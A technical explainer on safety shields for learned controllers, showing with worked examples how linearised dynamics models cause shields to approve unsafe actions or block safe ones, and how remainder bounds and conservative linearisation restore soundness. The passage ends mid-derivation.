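# Nonlinear effects of control actions in safety constraints for learned controllers

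## How a shield turns predictions about the state into limits on actions

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that reads the current state of a machine and returns an action for it, such as a steering angle for a car or a thrust for a drone's rotors. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. This procedure does not rule out dangerous actions during training or afterwards. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties for unsafe behaviour help but do not guarantee safety. A shield, or safety filter, is a separate component between the controller and the machine. It lets safe actions pass and changes the others.

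To decide whether an action is safe, a shield has to predict its consequences, and it has to do so quickly because the machine keeps moving during the computation. Many shields therefore use a linear model, in which doubling a change in the action doubles the change in the outcome. Cars, drones and robots don't behave exactly this way. When the model's prediction is wrong, the shield can approve an action that ends in a collision or block one that would have been harmless.

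### A car near an obstacle

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) applies a shield to an F1tenth racecar, a model car 51 cm long and 31 cm wide. The car's state consists of five numbers: the coordinates of its centre, s_x and s_y, its heading ψ, its speed v, and a running total kept by its built-in speed regulator. The action consists of a desired speed u₁, between 0 and 0.5 metres per second, and a steering command u₂, between −0.3 and 0.3, which in this model directly sets how fast the heading turns, in radians per second.

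The dynamics are the equation for how the state changes:

x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance, and the prime marks a rate of change over time. For the car, three of the five lines are

s_x' = v cos ψ,  s_y' = v sin ψ,  ψ' = u₂ + w₂

and the other two describe how the regulator brings the speed v towards u₁.

The disturbance w is an unknown but bounded influence. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give wind, motor wear and modelling error as examples. The shield works with a range for w because the exact value is unknown. Kochdumper and colleagues took their range from recordings of the real car, so that the model would cover the car's behaviour. For the rate of turn, the range was about ±0.01 radians per second.

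A digital controller sets a new action only at intervals and holds it constant in between, while the state keeps changing. With the steering command fixed at 0.3, the heading keeps turning for the whole interval, and the direction of travel turns with it.

### The test an action has to pass

The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, it includes more than the positions inside the obstacle, because a collision happens as soon as any part of the bodywork touches the obstacle. Whether a state is unsafe therefore depends on the car's heading ψ as well as its position. For example, the x-coordinate of the front left corner is s_x + 0.255 cos ψ − 0.155 sin ψ, in metres.

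The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, across all allowed starting states, actions and disturbances. Fixing the action leaves a smaller set, which contains only the states that action can produce. This set still contains more than one state because the disturbance is unknown and the sensors measure the starting state only to within some error.

A shield should allow an action only if no trajectory that the action can produce enters the unsafe set, under any allowed disturbance and at any time up to the planning horizon, the length of future time that the shield checks. Write F for the unsafe set, W for the range of disturbances and T for the horizon. The condition is then

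x(t) ∉ F for every t from 0 to T and every disturbance in W.

A rough calculation turns this into a limit on the action. Suppose a wall stands across the car's path, 1.2 m ahead of its centre, and the horizon is 2 seconds. The car drives straight at exactly the commanded speed u₁, without disturbance. After 2 seconds, its front bumper is 2u₁ + 0.255 m ahead of where its centre started. This distance must stay below 1.2 m, so u₁ must stay below about 0.47 m/s. The condition on position has become an inequality on the command, which is linear only because the car drives straight.

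The words "at any time" are easy to overlook when implementing a shield. A program that predicts the state only at the ends of its time steps can miss the car clipping a corner between them. Hsu and colleagues warn users of discrete-time models about this. Kochdumper and colleagues instead compute reachable sets for consecutive time intervals that together cover the whole horizon.

A shield with too short a horizon can approve an action that makes a later safety violation unavoidable. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a drone is still outside the unsafe set but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes one solution, which is to require that all predicted states at the end of the horizon lie in a safe terminal set, a region in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The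 basic shield of Kochdumper and colleagues has no such requirement, and its guarantee ends with the horizon. They suggest adding a fail-safe planner, or forcing every plan to finish at a safe standstill.

The shield's assumptions about later actions also matter. The simplest version assumes the car will hold one action for the entire horizon, which would often leave no safe action. For the racecar, Kochdumper and colleagues split the 2-second horizon into two segments with separate actions, and the car replans as soon as the previous computation finishes, well before the plan runs out.

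### What happens to an unsafe action

Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by how they use the result of the safety check. Suppose the controller facing the wall outputs a command of 0.5 metres per second, straight ahead.

- **Action replacement** swaps an unsafe action for some other action that has passed the test. The substitute may be a random draw from the safe actions or the output of a fail-safe controller, which here might simply brake to a stop.
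- **Action projection** picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. The car would drive at about 0.47 metres per second.
- **Action masking** works before the choice. The controller can select only from actions that have already passed, so it never gets to propose 0.5.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing filters replace or project.

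The three methods require different levels of detail in their predictions. Replacement can work with a check of whether one action is safe, plus a fallback action. Projection requires the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. The corrected action usually lies on that boundary, and a small error in the boundary then determines whether the car touches the wall. Masking requires a description of a large part of the set of safe actions in advance. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that with continuous actions this set often has a complicated, non-convex shape (one with dents or holes), which makes it hard to compute explicitly.

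### Linearisation

Linearisation replaces a curved function by its tangent at a chosen point. For a function g of one variable a, near the point a₀,

g(a) ≈ g(a₀) + g'(a₀)(a − a₀)

where g'(a₀) is the slope of g at a₀. The difference between the two sides is the linearisation error, or remainder. It is zero at a₀ and usually grows with the distance from it. For a car that points along the s_x axis, with ψ near 0, linearisation turns sin ψ into ψ and cos ψ into 1. On the linearised model, a small turn moves the car sideways and costs it no forward progress at all.

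The method is the same with several variables. The designer picks a reference state and action, or a whole reference trajectory, and replaces f with its value there plus a term proportional to the deviation in the state and another proportional to the deviation in the action.

Linear dynamics make the shield's optimisation problem easier to solve, because the predicted state then depends linearly on the actions, however many steps ahead the prediction goes. If the allowed states also form one convex region with flat sides, every safety condition is a linear inequality, and projection becomes a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly and reliably. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe the same difference for filters that plan a backup trajectory. These filters solve a quadratic program if the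 dynamics are linear and the constraints flat-sided, but a non-convex problem if the dynamics are nonlinear. They consider linear models of nonlinear systems desirable where the approximation error is small enough, and a shield's designer has to check that it is.

### Why an action that enters linearly can have a nonlinear effect

Many machines have dynamics that look halfway to linear already. A system is control-affine if its dynamics have the form

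x' = f₀(x) + G(x)u

(leaving out the disturbance), where f₀(x) is how the state would change with the action at zero and the matrix G(x) gives the influence of each action. Both may depend on the state in any way, but the action appears only to the first power. The racecar and typical wheeled robots are control-affine. This form is convenient because a condition on the present rate of change is linear in u, with no approximation.

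An action can have a nonlinear effect on the later state even when the state's rate of change is linear in the action. In the one-variable system x' = xu, with x starting at 1 and u held constant, the rate of change at any instant is proportional to u. But the action changes x, which changes how strongly the action works from then on. The solution is x(t) = e^(ut), which is exponential in the action.

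The same thing happens to a wheeled robot in a milder form. Rosenfelder, Bold and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Robots Based on a Bilinear Koopman Realization*, study a robot with two separately driven wheels, whose actions are its forward speed v and its rate of turn ω. If it starts at the origin with heading 0 and holds both for a time t, it ends at

s_x = v sin(ωt)/ω,  s_y = v(1 − cos(ωt))/ω.

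For small angles, the sideways displacement s_y is roughly ½vωt², which contains the product of the two actions. This product arises because the robot turns while it moves forward, even though the dynamics don't multiply one action by the other.

At v = 0.5 metres per second, turning for 2 seconds at 0.15 radians per second shortens the forward travel by 1.5 cm compared with driving straight. Turning at 0.3 radians per second shortens it by 5.9 cm, so doubling the action roughly quadruples the effect. The turning car's centre therefore stops further from the wall than the straight-line calculation predicts, but one of its front corners swings forward and cancels most of the extra clearance. As a result, the limit on speed depends on the sine and cosine of the steering command, and the set of safe actions has a curved boundary.

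Shorter time steps reduce this problem. Rosenfelder and colleagues note that the exact step-to-step model of such a robot need not be control-affine, but is approximately control-affine for short steps, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step length. *D-SafeMPC* (2026) gives the same order of error for the usual shortcut, Euler's method, which computes the rate of change at the start of a step and assumes that it stays constant. For the robot above, Euler's method with a single step predicts no sideways motion, while the true sideways motion is under a millimetre after a tenth of a second and 29 cm after 2 seconds.

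Dividing a shield's horizon into many small steps makes its prediction more accurate, but not linear in the actions. Each step may be almost perfectly linear in its own action, but the first action determines the heading at the start of the second step. The distance the robot moves sideways in the second step is then about the second speed command times the step's duration times the sine of the heading produced by the first turn command. After twenty such steps, the final position is a highly nonlinear function of the twenty actions.

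Passing the action through the machine's inertia first doesn't help either. Rosenfelder and colleagues also give a version of their robot model in which the actions are accelerations. In that version, G is a constant matrix, so the influence of the action on the rate of change never varies. But the nonlinearity is now in f₀, where the speed and heading that the actions build up still combine as v cos θ and v sin θ (θ is their symbol for the heading).

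### Sound and tight

A shield is sound if it never approves an unsafe action, and tight if it rarely forbids a safe one. Krasowski and colleagues express soundness by requiring that the actions the shield has verified be a subset of the safe actions. The shield is tighter when this subset leaves out less of the safe set, and engineers call the shortfall conservatism.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A robot that never moves is perfectly safe in a static environment, though Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may not want one, and a shield that approves every action is as tight as possible. They define the ideal filter as one that overrides only those actions that would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. They concede that nobody can compute this filter in reasonable time for most robots of practical interest.

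Koenighofer and colleagues sound more optimistic. They list not hindering safe actions among the characteristics of shields. The setting explains most of the difference. Their standard model has finitely many states and discrete time, such as a drone moving between the cells of a grid, so an algorithm can work out exactly which actions are safe. With continuous nonlinear dynamics, an exact reachable set generally cannot be computed, so the shield has to give up some tightness and block some safe actions. Even soundness depends on the model, because the shield will not keep the system out of a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless.

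*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives a way to measure tightness. It describes a filter that samples random sequences of future actions, and calls the filter ε-restrictive if it intervenes only when the chance of drawing a safe sequence is at most ε. At ε = 0, the filter intervenes only when the proposed action leaves no safe continuation. Two shields that both prevent every collision can have very different values of ε.

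Shields for nonlinear systems usually achieve soundness by computing an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set. If the enclosure misses the obstacle, so does every trajectory inside it, and the shield can approve the action. If the enclosure touches the obstacle, the shield must reject the action, even though the contact may be in a part of the enclosure that no trajectory reaches. The shield can therefore err only by rejecting safe actions, and a smaller enclosure makes it less conservative. A linear model's prediction is not an enclosure by itself, because the true state can be closer to the obstacle than predicted or farther away.

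## How a linear model approves unsafe actions and forbids safe ones

Taylor's theorem gives the size of the linearisation error. The sign of the error determines whether the shield approves an action that causes a collision or blocks a harmless manoeuvre.

### The size of the error

Let g be a quantity that depends on a single action, such as the height of a drone after half a second. If the action differs from the linearisation point a₀ by δ, then

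g(a₀ + δ) = g(a₀) + g'(a₀)δ + ½g''(ξ)δ²

Here g'' is the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes, and ξ is some point between a₀ and a₀ + δ. The linear model keeps the first two terms on the right, and the third is the linearisation error. Doubling δ doubles the change the model predicts but multiplies the error by about four. A model that is accurate for small corrections can therefore be inaccurate for large ones.

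With several actions, the error has a term for every pair of them:

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to actions i and j. The mixed terms are easy to miss in testing. If g = u₁u₂, an engineer who varies one action at a time sees a straight line every time. The error appears only when both actions change together.

Suppose a state is unsafe when some function h of it reaches a threshold C. The true value of h is the linear prediction plus an error r. If r is positive, the system is closer to danger than predicted, and the shield wrongly approves an action whose predicted h is below C by r or less. If r is negative, the shield wrongly forbids actions whose predictions lie just above C. The shield still judges actions correctly when their predictions are far from C, so the mistakes lie in a strip along the predicted boundary of the safe actions. Action projection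 also puts its corrected actions there.

### How the error grows over the horizon

A shield has to predict the state over its whole planning horizon, and the error builds up on the way. Write e for the difference between the true state and the linearised prediction. Subtracting one equation of motion from the other gives

e' = A(t)e + r(t)

where A(t) holds the slopes of the dynamics with respect to the state, and r(t) is now the second-order remainder of the dynamics at time t. New error enters through r(t) at every moment, while A(t) carries the old error forward and may amplify it. If the size of r never exceeds R and the size of A never exceeds L, the error after a time T is at most R(exp(LT) − 1)/L. That is about RT for a short horizon, and it grows exponentially for a long one.

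The remainder r(t) usually grows as well. The longer an action differs from the reference action, the further the state moves from the reference trajectory, and r(t) increases with the square of that distance.

The earlier one-variable system x' = xu, with the solution exp(uT), shows the effect. Linearising around u = 0 gives the model 1 + uT. For u = 0.1, the model predicts 1.1 after one second and the true value is 1.105. After two seconds the error has quadrupled, from 0.005 to 0.021. After ten seconds the model predicts 2 and the true value is 2.718.

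A shield that replans can linearise again around each new state. This improves its later decisions, but it must still check the current action using the existing linear model.

### Where the curvature comes from

Three features of the dynamics cause most of the trouble in vehicles and robots.

One is a product of state and action, as in x' = xu.

Another is rotation. A drone's rotors push along the drone's own axis, so tilting the body redirects the thrust. Kochdumper and colleagues test their shield on a simulated 27-gram quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with the equations (without noise)

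s_x'' = sin ψ (u₁ + u₂)/m,  s_z'' = cos ψ (u₁ + u₂)/m − g

where u₁ and u₂ are the thrusts of the two sides, m is the mass, ψ is the tilt, g is now gravity, and two primes mark an acceleration. The difference between the thrusts makes the drone tilt. Linearised around level hovering, cos ψ becomes 1, and the model predicts that tilting costs no height.

The largest allowed difference in thrust is only 0.003 newtons. Holding it for the half-second planning horizon tilts the drone by 43 degrees. If the total thrust equals the drone's weight, the drone sinks by about 2.3 cm in that time. With half the thrust difference, it sinks by about 0.6 cm, a quarter as much, which is consistent with the Taylor formula.

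The third feature is a product of two actions. When a controller sets both a car's speed and the angle of its front wheels, the car turns at a rate proportional to the speed times the tangent of that angle. A linear model fixes the effect of steering at the reference speed, so it underestimates that effect when the controller speeds the car up and steers at the same time.

### An example with two inputs

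Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate their method on a small artificial system that contains both kinds of product. Without its noise term, it is

x₁' = 4 + 2x₂u₁,  x₂' = 1.7 + u₁u₂

Both state variables start at 0, and the controller holds its two inputs constant for one second. The input u₁ lies between −1 and 0, and u₂ lies between 0 and 2. It is convenient to measure both from the middle of their ranges:

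u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5a,  u₂ = 1 + b,  with a and b between −1 and 1.

This system has an exact solution, so every verdict of a linear model can be checked. With constant inputs, x₂ grows at a constant rate, so x₂(t) = (1.7 + u₁u₂)t. Putting this into the first equation and integrating gives the state after one second:

x₁ = 4 + 1.7u₁ + u₁²u₂,  x₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

A state is unsafe if both 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8. Both sums increase throughout the one-second interval for every allowed input, so a trajectory that enters the unsafe set is still in it at the end. So checking only the end state is enough here, though not in general.

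Written in terms of a and b, the end state is

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.35a + 0.25b − 0.5ab + 0.25a² + 0.25a²b
x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5a − 0.5b + 0.5ab

Dropping every term that contains a product or a square leaves the linear model:

x₁ ≈ 3.4 + 0.35a + 0.25b,  x₂ ≈ 1.2 + 0.5a − 0.5b

Linearising the dynamics along the nominal trajectory, the one for a = b = 0, and solving the resulting equations gives the same two expressions. The model is wrong in both directions:

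| Inputs (a, b) | Predicted end state | True end state | Linear verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | (3.825, 0.95) | (3.7, 1.2) | safe | unsafe |
| (−0.12, −1) | (3.108, 1.64) | (3.048, 1.7) | unsafe | safe |

For the inputs (0.5, 1), the linear model gives a value of 7.625 for x₁ + 4x₂, below the threshold of 8, but the true value is 8.5. The error comes from the product u₁u₂. Raising u₂ lowers x₂ by an amount that depends on the size of u₁, and the linear model uses the nominal size, 0.5. This action also shrinks u₁ to a size of 0.25, so doubling u₂ from 1 to 2 leaves the product, and therefore x₂, unchanged.

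For the inputs (−0.12, −1), the other condition matters. The model predicts 4x₁ + x₂ = 14.072, just over the threshold of 14, but the true value is 13.892, just under it.

By area, about 50.0% of the whole square of inputs is safe, and the linear test approves 51.3%. Although these totals are close, the test wrongly approves 2.6% of the square and wrongly forbids 1.3%, so about one in twenty of the actions it approves is unsafe. The errors are largest far from the centre. Along the edge b = 1, for example, the linear test approves every a up to 0.66, while the true limit is 0.38.

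The results also depend on where the designer linearises the dynamics. Linearising once, at the starting state, takes less computation than linearising along the nominal trajectory. But x₂ is 0 at the start, so the linear model treats the term 2x₂u₁ as if it did not depend on u₁. The prediction for x₁ becomes 3.4 − 0.25a + 0.25b, where the coefficient of a has the wrong sign. This model wrongly approves 6.9% of the square and wrongly forbids 10.5%.

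These percentages come from one artificial system and would change with a different unsafe set. They also weight every action equally, but a trained controller chooses some actions more often than others, and a shield that uses projection often selects actions on the boundary.

### The safety layer of 2018

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) put a linear model of this kind directly after a neural network controller. They wanted to prevent all constraint violations during training without needing a model of the machine. Their safety layer learns from logged data how an action changes a few measured quantities, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall.

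For each such quantity c, which has to stay below a limit C, the layer uses the approximation

c(s') ≈ c(s) + g(s)·u

Here s is the current state, s' is the state one time step later, and u is the action. A small neural network computes g(s), a list of sensitivities with one entry per action. The model can depend on the state in a complicated way but is always linear in the action.

Dalal and colleagues fitted g by least squares to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, so g is an average slope over the actions in the data, unlike the tangent in the Taylor formula. Averaging can hide an effect entirely. For example, if turning left and turning right reduce a car's forward progress equally, the best-fitting slope for steering is zero.

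Linearity makes the correction very cheap. If u₀ is the action that the controller proposes, the nearest action that satisfies a single constraint is

u* = u₀ − λg(s),  λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·u₀ − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))

The numerator is the amount by which the predicted value exceeds the limit. If it is negative, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the formula moves the action in the direction that lowers the prediction fastest, until the prediction equals C. Dalal and colleagues note that this takes three lines of code.

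The same formula applies to the two-input example, where a and b are the actions and x₁ + 4x₂ must stay below 8. The linear prediction of this sum is 8.2 + 2.35a − 1.75b. Suppose the controller proposes a = 0.3 and b = 0, which is unsafe. The formula gives λ = 0.105 and corrects the action to a = 0.052 and b = 0.184. The prediction is then exactly 8, but the true value is 8.015, so the system still ends in the unsafe set. The same happens at every point with a > 0 on this part of the linear boundary.

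The closed form holds only if at most one constraint is active, meaning that it forces a change in the action. Dalal and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is the closest. For constraints that interact, they suggest learning a single model of a combined quantity, such as the smaller of two distances. This gave similar results on their simplest task.

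#### Its tests

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks:

- In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the controller sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a target without leaving an interval or a cube with sides of length 1.
- In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, it sets the thrust of a spaceship that has to reach a target without touching the walls.

Dalal and colleagues trained controllers using DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. They ran it with the safety layer, without any protection, and with a penalty for approaching the walls, using ten random seeds for each. No run with the safety layer violated a constraint on any task. Without the layer, many episodes ended in a violation, and none of the six penalty margins prevented this. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

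#### The case for linearity

The paper defends the linear model in a short remark, saying that linear approximations of nonlinear physical systems are accurate and well accepted in many fields. It gives aircraft design as an example, but the study it cites is about the nonlinear flight dynamics of hovering model insects.

The practical argument for a linear model is stronger. Dalal and colleagues first tried a neural network that took both state and action as inputs and could represent any curvature. They reported that it corrected actions to safe ones. But it needed gradient descent at every decision, careful tuning of step sizes and a separate penalty weight for each constraint, and it could get stuck in a local minimum. With the linear model, they could immediately compute the best solution to a simpler problem.

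#### Why it worked

The four tasks were also unusually favourable to a linear model because, as described, they contain none of the three sources of curvature above. In the ball tasks, the action is the velocity itself, so the ball's displacement in one step is the velocity times the duration, apart from some damping. The walls are flat, so the distance to a wall is almost exactly linear in the action. The spaceship's state includes its location and velocities but no heading, so its thrust apparently does not rotate.

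Short time steps help too, since the second-order error shrinks with the square of the step.

The remaining protection came from safety margins, which absorb any prediction error smaller than the margin. The ball could move between 0 and 1, but the safety layer began correcting it outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. In the corridor, which was 1 unit wide, the layer kept a gap of 0.05 from each wall.

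The spaceship also needed the margin because the formula has no term for changes that happen without an action. With the engines off, it predicts that the distance to the wall will stay the same, even while the ship coasts towards it. The margin therefore also has to cover the braking distance, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the available deceleration.

Slack makes a shield more conservative. In the two-input example, lowering the limit from 8 to 7.35 removes every wrong approval but raises the share of the square that the linear test wrongly forbids from 1.3% to 7.0%. The required margin was calculated from the exact solution. Without an exact solution, a designer needs a bound on the remainder or has to guess the margin.

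### Several constraints and longer horizons

The assumption of one active constraint fails when several robots have to avoid each other. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) kept the linear model but solved the full quadratic program numerically. They simulated three agents that move in a plane and set their own accelerations. Under normal conditions, the agents never collided during or after training.

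When random disturbances pushed the agents after each step, the safety layer reduced collisions during training only from about 195,000 to 112,000. The main problem was infeasibility. In many states, no action satisfied all the linear constraints, so the layer could not compute a correction. This affected 56.7% of the episodes.

The remedy was to let the program violate the constraints at a large penalty, so that it always returned the least bad action. Collisions dropped to about 3,900. When the agents started in unsafe positions instead, the strict version had about 27,200 collisions and the relaxed version about 4,000. Both versions used the same form of linear model, so most of the strict version's failures here must have come from a lack of feasible actions rather than from curvature.

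Other methods aim to handle several constraints with little computation. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges them into one function using a smooth substitute for the maximum, which makes a closed-form correction possible again. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, has five linear constraints on three torques. At most three independent constraints can be active in three dimensions, so its exact version tries the possible combinations of active constraints. If none works, it applies the controller's original torque, limited only by what the motors can produce.

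The 2018 layer is also limited to looking one step ahead. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) replaces the one-step quantity with a constraint derived from a limit on the whole trajectory. To keep the projection simple, it again approximates this constraint to first order in the action, so the Taylor error remains. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to learn the parameters of a predictive quadratic program. It gives a sufficient condition for lasting safety but leaves the handling of uncertainty in the system to future work.

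### Tests on more strongly nonlinear machines

The safety layer did worse when other groups tried it on legged robots, quadrotors and cars. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, measured how often trained controllers violated a constraint in six simulated tasks:

| Task | Violations without protection | Violations with the safety layer |
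|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% of steps | 12.7% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| Quadrotor following a circular path | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Car in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear approximation and the layer's failure to account for risks beyond the next step. A third possible cause is the safety signal in their experiment, which was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Dalal and colleagues had designed the layer for quantities that change smoothly, such as distances. A signal that jumps from 0 to 1 doesn't change as the robot approaches the limit, and no straight line fits it well.

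The paper's alternative, the Unrolling Safety Layer, learns a nonlinear estimate of future violations and adjusts the action step by step along its gradient. On the quadrotor task, this correction alone reduced violations to 0.6%. On the speed-limit task, it left 38.9% when placed behind an ordinary controller, three times as many as the linear layer, but 0.6% when combined with a controller trained to respect the constraint. Accounting for curvature doesn't help if the search starts too far from a safe action.

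*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, reports a similar result for a simulated racecar with a speed limit. With the safety layer, the car still broke the limit in about 76 of the 500 steps of an episode. The group also used a signal of 0 or 1 in these tests, and trained the linear model alongside the controller instead of beforehand.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the layer with an unprotected controller in eight settings in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In five of them, the violation rate over the whole of training was higher with the layer, by up to 21%. The paper reports identical violation figures for the layer in two of the eight settings, which may be a copying error. Its own method, which tests actions in the simulator and so needs no linear approximation, had no violations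 in any setting.

The study attributes the layer's failure partly to highly nonlinear dynamics, but more to the fact that there may be no action that reduces the danger within one step. In a simulation of the whole range of actions from a randomly chosen unsafe state, no action reduced the danger when it was measured by distance alone, so even a perfect one-step model would not have identified a safe action. Adding the speed of approach to the measure made safe actions available.

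*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with eight types of robot, compared the linear layer with the Unrolling Safety Layer and found that the linear layer's success varied with the robot. It was highly effective on a drone and a three-jointed arm. On the Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motor torques, the linear approximation was less accurate and violations rose significantly. The two methods also differ in how far they look ahead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity.

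The *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm* study isolates this effect in a much simpler experiment. A simulated robot sets its speed and rate of turn every 0.01 seconds as it moves past a round obstacle. The dynamics are control-affine, so a condition on the present rate of change of the danger measure is exactly linear in the action. When the controller chose actions by this condition, the danger measure suddenly jumped to a large positive value between the 50th and 60th steps, despite the short time step. Another version of the controller used the predicted danger at the end of each time step, which includes the second-order terms, and the danger measure fell steadily until the robot was safe.

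## Bounding what the linear model leaves out

A linear model becomes sound once the shield adds a set that contains every possible linearisation error. The shield needs only a range for the error, and can then treat it as one more bounded disturbance. Write z for the state and the action listed together, z* for the linearisation point and J for the slopes of the dynamics there. Leaving out the ordinary disturbance, the dynamics become

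x' ∈ f(z*) + J(z − z*) + L

where L is a set that contains every remainder that can occur. Every trajectory of the real system satisfies this condition, so an enclosure of everything the condition allows also encloses the true reachable set. The enclosure is larger than it needs to be, because it allows for the worst remainder even where the remainder is close to zero.

### A range for the remainder

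Taylor's theorem gives the remainder of the i-th line of the dynamics as

½ dᵀ Hᵢ(ξ) d,  d = z − z*

This is the earlier double sum over pairs of actions, extended to the state and written with a matrix Hᵢ of second derivatives, the Hessian. Since the point ξ is unknown, the shield has to use the largest value that each second derivative can take anywhere in the region. If the j-th entry of d never exceeds γⱼ in size, the remainder never exceeds

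½ Σⱼ Σₖ γⱼ γₖ max|Hᵢ,ⱼₖ|

Interval arithmetic can bound these maxima. It evaluates a formula with ranges in place of numbers, and the resulting range is certain to contain every true value. The range can be too wide because the method treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For x between 1 and 2, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x.

*Safe adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (Buerger and Cannon, 2025) bounds the linear model's error using only first derivatives. The error equals the deviation d times the difference between the slope at some point between z* and z* + d and the slope at z*, so bounds on the slope over the region give bounds on the error. For a quadratic function, this bound is twice the Taylor bound at the edge of the region.

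### Conservative linearisation

The bound depends on how far the state moves away from z*, which is what the reachable set is supposed to determine. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (2008), deal with this circularity by guessing a set and then checking the guess. They divide the horizon into short time steps and do the following in each:

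1. Linearise the dynamics near the centre of the current set, shifted by half a step of motion. The centre is the point that minimises their error bound.
2. Compute the reachable set of the linear model as if it had no error.
3. Enlarge this set by an allowance. The user chooses a number θ for each state variable, the fastest rate at which linearisation error may widen the set. The enlarged set is the guess, and θ also determines the largest admissible remainder.
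4. Bound the remainder over the enlarged set.
5. If the bound is within the admissible limit, accept it, and widen the set from step 2 by the amount that this remainder can cause. Otherwise, split the starting set in two and repeat the computation for each half.

The check in step 5 is sufficient because the state moves continuously and starts inside the guessed set. As long as the state stays in that set, the remainder stays within the bound and is therefore too small to push the state out.

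As an example, suppose the earlier system x' = xu starts at x = 1, the action u ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a time step lasts half a second. Linearising around x = 1 and u = 0 gives the model x' = u, with remainder (x − 1)u. The linear model reaches values from 0.75 to 1.25 in one step. Guessing a remainder bound of θ = 0.2 widens this range to 0.65–1.35. On the wider range, the remainder is at most 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 in magnitude, which is below 0.2, so the guess holds. The final enclosure runs from 0.66 to 1.34, while the system actually reaches values from 0.78 to 1.28.

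The same allowance fails in the second step, where the state can start anywhere within 0.34 of the centre. The guess extends 0.69 to either side, and the remainder can reach 0.34, which exceeds the allowance. Raising the allowance to θ = 0.4 makes the check succeed, but the remainder bound rises to 0.39 and the enclosure becomes 0.22 to 1.78, compared with a true range of 0.61 to 1.65. A wider set allows a larger remainder, which widens the next set.

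If the time step is too long, no guess works. In a single step of two seconds, for example, the linear model reaches values up to 1 from the centre, so the guess extends 1 + 2θ to either side. The remainder can then be as large as 0.5 + θ, which is always more than the allowed θ.

#### Splitting and its cost

Althoff and colleagues represent the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, called generators, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. Adding zonotopes and applying linear maps to them takes little computation, even in many dimensions. The algorithm splits a zonotope in two by halving a generator and shifting the centre to either side. It tries each generator and keeps the split that reduces the error most.

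Every split adds a set that the algorithm has to carry forward, although it can discard sets that earlier ones cover. On a 2008 desktop computer, the computation took 18 seconds for a chain of 6 connected water tanks and 704 seconds for a chain of 30. According to the paper, the method may get stuck on highly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

Later work keeps the same scheme. *Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) applies this remainder bound to spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere, and splits the set whenever the error exceeds a tolerance. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) also accepts a guess only if the recomputed set lies inside it, but describes the error as uncertainty in the slopes of the linear model.

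Althoff and colleagues recommend splitting the set of states, because uncertainty about the state usually contributes most of the error. For a shield that examines all allowed actions at once, the actions may contribute most of it instead, because the range of actions is wide and the shield's sensors measure the current state fairly well.

### The price in the two-input example

In the two-input example from Kochdumper and colleagues, a and b measure the inputs from the middle of their ranges, and an action is safe if it keeps either x₁ + 4x₂ below 8 or 4x₁ + x₂ below 14. The linear prediction of the first sum is 8.2 + 2.35a − 1.75b. The exact solution contains three more terms:

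1.5ab + 0.25a² + 0.25a²b

Over the whole square of inputs, these terms are largest at a = b = 1, where they add up to 2. A sound shield adds 2 to every prediction and still requires a result below 8. It therefore certifies the actions with

2.35a − 1.75b < −2.2

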